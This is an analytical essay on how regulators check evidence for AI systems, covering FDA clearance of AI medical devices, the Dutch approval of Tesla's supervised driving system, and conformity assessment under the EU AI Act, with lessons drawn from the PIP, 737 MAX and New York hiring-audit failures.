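Hardware is one alternative explanation, as the last two rows of the table show. A scanner with built-in AI can be recalled for a faulty cable, which no study of the AI would have found. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, recalls caused by hardware will seem to result from the missing study. Hardware could explain the whole gap between 2.6% and 7.8% only if it were part of about 57% of the devices without a study and 5% of those with one. That split seems extreme, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap. Lee and colleagues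 did not adjust for hardware.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may rush products to market, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have more customers to notice faults and larger departments to report them. A company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in general, in which case its products would have fewer faults even if the study found none.

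More evidence before release does not guarantee fewer recalls. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that over a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the past decade had serious recalls, although such devices normally face the strictest review. Because these devices are more dangerous to begin with, a simple comparison of recall rates can be misleading, and their recall rate doesn't show that clinical studies are useless.

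A later model that predicts recalls, *PROACTIVE-AI*, relies most heavily on the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. Its developers see this as independent support for the 2025 finding, but they built the model on Lee and colleagues' dataset, so we would expect some agreement. Better evidence would come from comparing similar products and checking whether a clinical study could have detected each fault. By the rule of three, a study of 300 patients without a failure only shows that the failure rate is below 1%.

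### The case for the present system

Defenders of the FDA's approach can point out that about 94% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data had no recall. They can also argue that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies and that the FDA receives reports of faults that outsiders cannot fully see. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede this. They also concede that they had no comparison group of devices without AI, for which the evidence may be equally thin.

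The time trials take is a stronger argument against requiring them before clearance. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A company that updates its software twice a year would have released about nine new versions in that time. For rare outcomes, the necessary trial may be impossible. Qin and colleagues calculate that proving a benefit for the patients with the fewest arterial deposits would require an impractically large trial. Delay also harms patients, as the business lobby argues in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device makers, who profit from quick clearance, but the harm to patients is still real.

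The low recall rate is the weakest part of this defence. Recalls, like incident reports, leave out faults that nobody notices, such as a tumour that the software failed to mark. The Epic sepsis model, which reached hospitals without FDA clearance, missed two-thirds of cases for years with no recall. The point about unpublished evidence is true, but a hospital choosing between two products can't compare evidence it can't see. It would be reasonable to accept the present system for tools whose mistakes are easy to see and correct, and to ask for more evidence when a wrong output can change a patient's treatment without anyone noticing.

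### Staged evidence and clearances that expire

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Before clearance, the manufacturer would test the device on past data from varied groups of patients and publish results for each group. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study with at least 500 participants in normal clinical work. After clearance, it would have to run a trial at several centres, with at least 2,000 participants and patient outcomes as the main result.

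The order is sensible, because cheap tests come first and patients need not wait for the slowest one. The fixed numbers are less convincing. The paper's defence of the figure of 500 is partly that most existing trials are smaller, but that doesn't show that 500 is enough. With 2,000 participants in two equal groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 10% to about 6.5%. In a breast-screening trial of that size, the expected number of interval cancers would be fewer than two in each group, too few to draw any conclusions about them. Regulators should base the size of each trial on the outcome and the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

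Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective tests before clearance or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A company that can sell its product indefinitely has little reason to finish a trial, and an expiry date would give it a strong one. The EU's 2017 regulation already limits device certificates to five years, but a company can renew one without having run a trial, so a time limit helps only if renewal requires specific new evidence.

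For the emergency-call assistant, a two-year limit could work. The trial of waiting times described earlier needs about 6,400 life-threatening calls, and two regions with 2,000 such calls a year each would take at least nineteen months to supply them. A trial large enough to detect a reduction in deaths would need nine times as many calls, so the regulator would have to accept shorter waits as the outcome or include many more regions.

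Enforcement would be the hard part, because by the expiry date hospitals may have reorganised their work around the product, and a regulator will hesitate to remove it over a trial that is six months late. The regulator should therefore decide at the start what happens if the data are late or disappointing. It could, for example, bar sales to new customers first and withdraw the clearance later.

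### Approving updates in advance

AI software changes too often for a full review of every version. US law therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

The plan has three parts. The first describes each change, such as retraining a mammography tool on images from a new make of scanner. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update, including the results the update must achieve. For the mammography tool, it might require a test on 2,000 new scans, with no significant loss of accuracy on the old scanners. If the update fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The third part assesses the benefits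 and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The plan is a good answer to the complaint that regulation prevents software from changing, and it makes the manufacturer choose its pass marks before it knows the results. But the plan's value depends on its tests. If each update may be 1 point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points, much as in a chain of predicates. Each update should therefore be compared with both the version the FDA originally reviewed and the latest one. And if nobody has shown that the original tool helps patients, a series of well-tested updates will not show it either.

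### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has recently paid more attention to what happens after release, though most of its steps are still preparatory. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include completing this guidance and issuing a draft on generative AI.

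In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the FDA's discussion paper would classify risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. That seems better suited to language models than looking for a similar older product, since a chatbot that orders medication has little in common with one that explains a leaflet, even if both run on the same model. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

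The most concrete step was an FDA contract for ECRI (2026), an American healthcare safety non-profit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, which ECRI announced on 3 December 2026. In November it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), so results will probably take some time. The project will need figures on use and patient outcomes as well as fault reports. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals to decide how they will detect a failing device and who has the authority to switch it off.

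## What has the approval of driving systems shown?

The FDA judges most AI devices on tests that the manufacturer ran. European vehicle authorities also test driving systems themselves, on tracks and public roads, before anyone can buy them. Combining several kinds of evidence can catch faults that any single test would miss. But no authority can drive a test car far enough to show directly that a system rarely kills people. The Dutch authority has also kept secret most of its test evidence on Tesla's driver assistance system, the most disputed recent case, so outsiders can't tell how good that evidence was.

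### Type approval and its layers

In type approval, an authority examines a design before sale, and the manufacturer can then sell every vehicle or component built to that design. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 of these approvals a year, for whole cars and for components such as driver assistance systems. RDW points out that in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them once they are in use.

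Many of the technical requirements are UN regulations under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. Manufacturers therefore do not have to repeat the same tests in every country, but drivers in one country may depend on tests that another country's authority ran.

A traditional requirement is a limit that a tester can measure, such as the distance a car needs to stop from a given speed. Software that decides when to brake is harder to test, because it could pass any fixed list of tests and still fail in a situation just outside the list. Authorities therefore use several layers of evidence. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, list the layers that RDW uses for driver assistance. Each can reveal something that the others miss:

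| Layer | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the manufacturer's safety management | Whether the company would find and fix faults, including in later versions | Whether today's car brakes in time |
| Review of the argument that the design is safe | Known hazards without a safeguard or a test | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Simulation, after a check of the simulator | Results in thousands of variations, some too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
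| Track tests | How the real car, tyres and brakes behave | The variety of real traffic |
| Road tests | Situations that no tester planned | Rare events and the habits of ordinary owners |
| Monitoring after approval | Rarer faults, and how owners behave after months of use | Faults that nobody reports |

The five layers before approval are likely to miss some of the same dangerous faults. If nobody at the company thinks of low sun shining into the cameras, glare will be absent from the safety argument, the simulation and the track tests, and only a road test in low sun would reveal the problem. If each layer missed 20% of dangerous faults and their misses were unrelated, only about 0.03% would get past all five (0.2⁵), but shared misses would raise that share.

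### Safety cases and the credibility of simulation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. In a hypothetical example, a company prepares one for a driverless shuttle that follows a fixed route through a town, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h. The main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on that route. One supporting claim is that it stops for pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. As evidence, the company offers 50,000 simulated encounters and 200 track runs with a dummy, all without a collision. These results apply only to clean sensors, so the company also has to show that the shuttle detects a dirty sensor and pulls over.

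Setting out the argument like this helps an assessor find its weakest step. By the rule of three, 200 track runs without a collision show only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The simulated runs give a bound of 0.006%, but only for simulated pedestrians on a simulated street. The relevance of that lower bound to real streets depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, which regulators call its credibility.

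To test the simulator's credibility, the company can repeat the track runs in it and compare the results. If the real shuttle needs up to 0.9 m more to stop than the simulated one, simulated runs that ended less than 0.9 m from the pedestrian should not count as passes. The comparison is valid only for the conditions it covered. If every track run took place on dry asphalt, the simulator's results for wet cobbles remain unproven. A simulator that models braking accurately can also still produce camera images that are cleaner than real ones.

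The company writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so an assessor has to search for hazards the case omits as well as check the ones it covers.

### How RDW assessed Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised, or FSD Supervised. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over at once. Despite the system's name, the car is not legally self-driving. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and eventually loses access to the system for a while.

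RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. Its experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

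RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas that didn't have the system. This comparison is sensible because both groups were modern cars of the same make, but the drivers may have differed. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland, according to the Finnish transport agency (Traficom, 2026), and RDW has not said who drove elsewhere. An employee whose job is to watch for mistakes will probably catch more of them than a commuter who has used the system every day for six months.

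The difference matters because Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk. To take over, a driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to grasp it, possibly while it is turning. At 80 km/h, the car travels 11 m for every half-second this takes. Automation bias may add to the delay.

### Why a neural network needed exemptions

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed under a driver's supervision. According to Electrek (2026), the regulation requires measures to prevent drivers from relying too much on the system. Manufacturers must also report safety-critical incidents and submit a performance report at least once a year. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly.

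In a traditional driver assistance system, one part of the software detects the surroundings, another plans a manoeuvre and a third carries it out. Engineers can write legal limits, such as a maximum sideways acceleration during a lane change, into the planning part. An end-to-end system like Tesla's is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so it has no separate planning part where engineers could write such limits.

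According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, such a system may not meet every requirement of Regulation No. 171 because it is sometimes impractical to hold it to specific limits, and because traditional tests assume that a tester can repeat a result. If slightly different light can change how the network drives, one successful run is weaker evidence than it would be for simpler software.

Tesla also needed exemptions for the system's functions. The existing rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways, but FSD Supervised also works hands-free in towns and on country roads. When the system cannot determine the speed limit with certainty, it can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic.

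Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows the approval of technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and present test results that prove the equivalence. The approval is at first valid only in the country that granted it. Other EU countries may recognise it while they wait for a vote on EU-wide authorisation.

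This standard is reasonable in principle, because a rule written for older technology shouldn't keep out something better. But it is hard to apply, because a rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel includes no crash rate to compare against. Showing that hands-free driving in towns is equally safe requires comparing how often problems occur with each kind of driving, which is difficult because serious crashes are rare.

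If EU countries authorise the system, Article 40 requires the European Commission to adapt the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee that meets in private would set policy for the whole continent based on one national approval. The objection has some merit, although later manufacturers would still need approval for their own systems.

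### What 24 million kilometres can prove

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". Suppose that the 1.8 million km before approval had also been free of serious crashes, which RDW has not claimed. The rule of three then gives these upper bounds on the crash rate:

3 / 1.8 million km = 1 per 600,000 km

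3 / 24 million km = 1 per 8 million km

Fatal crashes are much rarer than either bound. In the Netherlands, very roughly one person dies for every 200 million km that motor vehicles travel. The table takes this as the average rate of fatal crashes and shows how easily a dangerous system could avoid one by luck:

| Distance | Upper bound if no fatal crash occurs | Chance of none if twice as deadly as average | Chance of none if ten times as deadly |
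|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km | 1 per 600,000 km | 98% | 91% |
| 24 million km | 1 per 8 million km | 79% | 30% |
| 600 million km | 1 per 200 million km | 0.2% | almost 0% |

Even 24 million km without a death would therefore be weak evidence about fatal crashes. Showing that the system is no deadlier than average would take about 600 million km without a fatal crash, or more than four years at the pace of those first two months. The average is also a lenient standard, since it includes old cars and drunk drivers.

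Requiring 600 million km before approval would be unreasonable, because only a large fleet of customers could drive that far. Testers can learn more from frequent events, such as near-collisions or running a red light. If a certain kind of near-collision happened once every 10,000 km, 1.8 million km of driving would include about 180, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. But near-collisions may be a poor guide to deaths, because a system could brake more smoothly than people do in ordinary traffic and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

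RDW does not define "relevant incidents" in its explanation, so its report of zero is hard to interpret. If ordinary new cars had one injury crash every 3 million km, about eight would be expected in 24 million km, and having none would be remarkable. But if an incident is relevant only when the software was clearly at fault, the zero could leave out crashes in which a driver failed to correct the software in time. The total distance is also hard to interpret. It comes to only 600 km per car, perhaps because RDW counted only driving with the system switched on, or because many cars received the system late.

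By late November, the claim had become that RDW had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April (TecStudio, *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla*, 2026). RDW may still have examined incidents and decided not to act on them.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla has promoted the system with much stronger safety claims, based on figures from the United States. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes slides that a Tesla manager sent to Swedish regulators in April. According to the slides, Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026) reports that Reuters asked eleven independent researchers to examine the method behind these figures, and ten considered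 the figures misleading marketing.

The most serious flaw is that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. For its own cars it counted crashes that set off an airbag, but the US figure included much milder ones. Suppose two groups of cars each have ten crashes over the same distance, and two of the ten set off an airbag. Comparing the two airbag crashes in one group with all ten in the other makes the first group look five times safer, although the two groups have identical crash records. Tesla also compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

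The slides also claimed that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. That would require replacing every US vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla at least seven times as safe. The researchers' criticism seems justified, but it shows only that these figures are no evidence of how safe the system is, not that the system is dangerous.

RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) adds that RDW denied receiving misleading data but confirmed that it relied partly on data from Tesla. Norwegian officials who reviewed information from the Dutch assessment told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the data European regulators have seen do. This gives some support to RDW's account, so RDW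 probably based its decision on better evidence than the slides. The US figures may have had some influence elsewhere, because a Greek regulator supported approval by citing unspecified data "from the other side of the Atlantic".

Outsiders can't check the better evidence. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW refused to release its test documents or explain how it measured safety, because it has to protect trade secrets. RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April and "at least as safe" in June, but published no data for either claim. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on the European rules, saw no reason why the details couldn't be public.

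Some secrecy is legitimate, for example about how the neural network works, but a competitor could not copy the software from figures on how often drivers had to take over per 1,000 km. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. This pressure does not prove that RDW gave way, but it strengthens the case for publishing the results.

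ETSC sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for evidence that the system adds safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asks how hands-free driving affects reaction times, whether the sensors detect a phone in the driver's hand, whether RDW tested the system at night, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. In its June explanation, RDW gave the scale of its tests but no figures on reaction times or overreliance.

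ETSC also asked about two US investigations into the system, one into traffic violations such as ignoring red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when the cameras can't see properly. RDW says the European and US versions are not comparable because their software differs. That is a fair reason not to assume that the European version has the same faults, and an equally good reason to disregard Tesla's US safety record when judging it.

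### The speed setting and the EU vote

The most concrete change to the system since its approval came from a dispute about speeding. The version approved in April let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, or 75 km/h where the limit was 50 km/h. The car would not always drive that fast, and motorways had a separate cap. A car that crashes at 75 km/h has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as one that crashes at 50 km/h.

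Tesla defended the setting by arguing that the system may misread a speed limit and drive too slowly, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic when others don't. Traficom acknowledged these reasons but pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), an Estonian official shared the concern about speeding but said that Estonia had approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Holding the driver responsible does not prevent the car from speeding.

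On 3 November, RDW approved cutting the margin to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In the same example, the highest setting is now 55 km/h, at which the car has 1.21 times the energy it has at the limit. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, a name less likely to mislead drivers. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h and that they get earlier warnings when they stop paying attention.

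Officials in several countries objected to the design of the speed setting, which worked as Tesla intended, so more test driving would not have settled the argument. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Germany made its support conditional on the 10% limit and a new name. It also reports that RDW found no harmful effects from the changes and saw no need to amend the approval. That seems reasonable for changes that mostly restrict the system, but RDW should still check whether slower cars cause the traffic problems that Tesla predicted.

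As of 5 December 2026, EU countries had not voted on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December, after two meetings without a vote. Authorisation needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen have already accepted the Dutch approval. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland did so on 10 November.

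France, once among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) calls this support crucial because most of the countries that have approved the system are small. However, Jakobi reports that the Commission and the other parties still considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. If the countries reject the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

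### UN rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for cars that drive without human supervision. It is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Rejection seems unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the UK all support it.

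The regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, proof that its simulations are credible, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. Cars must also record safety data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The forum also prepared a global regulation with similar requirements to bring countries with other certification systems, such as the United States, closer to the same approach.

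The case for this flexibility is that a driverless car meets far more situations than any list of tests could include, and manufacturers could tune their software to pass a fixed list. But two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, also says that a driverless system must match or exceed a competent human driver, which is hard to measure. If competent drivers have half as many fatal crashes as average, or one per 400 million km, a manufacturer would need to drive 1.2 billion km without a fatal crash to show directly that its system meets this standard. Before release, it has to rely on a safety case that draws on simulation and less serious events.

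Tesla's European record would be of limited use in such a case, because it describes the car and an attentive driver together. To learn how the software would perform alone, an assessor would need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't. Takeovers are easy to log, but estimating what would have happened without them requires simulating each one, so the estimate is only as reliable as the simulator.

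The draft guidance for the new rules includes reporting templates and thresholds that define which critical occurrences manufacturers must report. If such thresholds were published, readers could tell what an authority means when it reports no relevant incidents.

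## Who checks the evidence, and how reliable is the check?

RDW tested Tesla's system itself before approving it, although it also used Tesla's data. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will not face an outside examiner before release, because the AI Act lets them assess their own evidence. Outside checks can also fail, as they did for PIP breast implants, the Boeing 737 MAX and recruitment software in New York City. In each case, the companies had too much control over who did the checking or what the checkers saw.

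### Three routes to a conformity assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* determines who carries out the assessment:

| Type of system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and emergency calls | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
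| Biometrics, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The company behind the emergency-call assistant therefore decides for itself whether its tests are good enough. The Commission can extend outside assessment to uses like this one, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

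Biometric systems include those that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use such a system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body. Other providers can avoid an outside assessment by following the standards, but so far the Commission has listed only the one on quality management. If it has neither listed the others nor issued a substitute by December 2027, every provider of a biometric system will need an outside assessment.

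Late standards could have the same effect on regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip the notified body only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

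Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise the decision to borrow procedures from product law. They work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, so the classification can miss risks that come from the AI. They also question whether the borrowed procedures suit AI. In one, an assessor checks that each unit leaving the factory matches an approved design. This can catch a badly welded lift, but copies of a program are normally identical, so a program's faults are more likely to be in the design.

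### What the provider checks under Annex VI

The compliance firm Standard Intelligence summarises self-assessment in three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. Second, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Third, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

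The procedure requires no new test, and the person who verifies the file can be the person who wrote it. In the earlier example, 2 misplaced emergencies in 4,000 test calls were not enough to show that the assistant met its limit. A manager who wants to release it may sign off after looking only at the observed rate, while a statistician with no stake in the release would ask for more test calls.

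### What a notified body checks under Annex VII

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body first assesses the provider's quality system, including its procedures for design, testing and data. It then examines the technical documentation, and can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. Sometimes it also examines the AI system itself.

If the evidence seems thin, the notified body can demand more or ask the provider for further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate ones itself. It can request access to the trained model's internal parameters only if it gives reasons and shows that every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient.

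After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the changes require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

A notified body can thus certify a system without running it if it finds the provider's tests convincing. That would be a mistake for the call assistant, because the assessor could learn a lot from even a small test. If the company had misreported 2% of its results, an assessor who reran 200 randomly chosen test calls would have a 98% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

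The assessor needs calls the company has never seen, because rerunning old calls would not reveal that the company had left out the difficult ones. With 300 new life-threatening calls, the assessor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 1%, ten times the limit. At a true rate of 0.3%, the chance would be only 59%. A test of this size can expose a badly wrong claim but is far too small to confirm that the assistant meets the limit.

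### How many notified bodies are there?

No notified bodies appear to have been designated under the AI Act, although its rules on designation have applied since August 2025. *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of these bodies.

DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council to assess biometric AI, and BSI, its British counterpart, obtained temporary accreditation on 24 March 2026. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent, but a national authority must still designate it and notify the Commission and the other EU countries. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may carry out these assessments.

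Medical devices are likely to be the first large test. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation under the AI Act to start in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the duties begin in August 2028. Under the EU's 2017 device regulation, notified bodies could apply from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019. At that pace, the first body would be designated under the AI Act in spring 2028, a few months before the deadline.

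As a temporary solution, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, including on competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the duties begin. The amended article sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for a decision could keep issuing certificates.

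BSI (2026) argues that an assessment body reusing an old designation should still have to meet the AI Act's own requirements, including the duty to run tests when the provider's are inadequate. BSI sells these assessments and would gain if weaker competitors stayed out, but the concern is reasonable because an organisation that is good at checking pacemakers may well have nobody who can test a language model.

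### What device assessors already ask

The AI Act's main duties do not yet apply, so notified bodies have gained most of their experience with AI from medical devices. In 2024, Team-NB adopted a questionnaire that German notified bodies had developed for AI devices. It covers the competence of the development team, the origin and labelling of the data, the separation of training and test data, the choice of model and metrics, and monitoring after release. The German bodies had also held that a device that keeps learning in use generally cannot be certified unless the manufacturer can keep its changes within validated limits.

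These are the right subjects, but most of the answers are documents. A manufacturer can describe an excellent procedure for labelling scans and still have wrong labels. An assessor can check the labels by having two radiologists relabel a random sample of 100 scans.

Assessors also need to apply the questions consistently. VDE, a German certification organisation, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence required for each duty. The standard could reduce differences between notified bodies, which matter because a provider can choose which body to use.

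### PIP: certificates for a product nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and the implants' design. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the fraud. In those years it neither had the implants tested nor examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying the wrong silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased.

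The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old device law gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but did require them to act on signs that a device might not comply. The newer device regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices.

Annex VII of the AI Act requires only "periodic audits" and lets the notified body decide whether to run further tests. Medical AI is still covered by device law, which requires surprise visits, but a biometric system may never get one. A dishonest provider could show the assessor a system set to a higher reasoning effort than the one it sells. To catch this, an assessor has to buy or borrow the version customers use and test it without warning.

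### The 737 MAX: checkers employed by the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do part of its certification work. These employees represent the FAA while doing it, but the manufacturer still pays them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

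Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA certification engineers later told the US transport department's inspector general that they had not known about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation.

Boeing had also counted on pilots to correct a malfunction. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. According to the investigation, Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA. An assessor of the call assistant could make the same mistake by accepting the claim that "a trained person supervises the system" without seeing measurements.

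The FAA had delegated such work to manufacturers for decades while US air travel became much safer, so delegation can work. Manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new aircraft best. The arrangement failed when those people could not safely report bad news and the FAA no longer knew enough to ask for it.

### Local Law 144: audits that few employers published

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

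The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects different groups. If it selects 60 of 200 women (30%) and 80 of 200 men (40%), the women's ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, although a low one could be evidence in a discrimination case. It also doesn't require auditors to test whether the software identifies good applicants, and software that picked people at random would get nearly perfect ratios in a large enough audit.

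*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found published audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't "substantially assist" a decision. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, which is a serious defect in a law meant to inform applicants.

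In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such software to the city's helpline, the helpline did not direct 75% of them to the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

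Complaints are a weak way to enforce this law because rejected applicants and callers in an emergency queue rarely know that software was involved.

### Payment, access and paperwork

An auditor whose client chooses and pays it risks losing business by reporting a fault. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. They gave a random group of factories auditors who were assigned by lot, paid from a central pool and subject to random repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as a pass, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone, but the experiment is still much better evidence than an auditor's assurance that fees do not affect its judgement.

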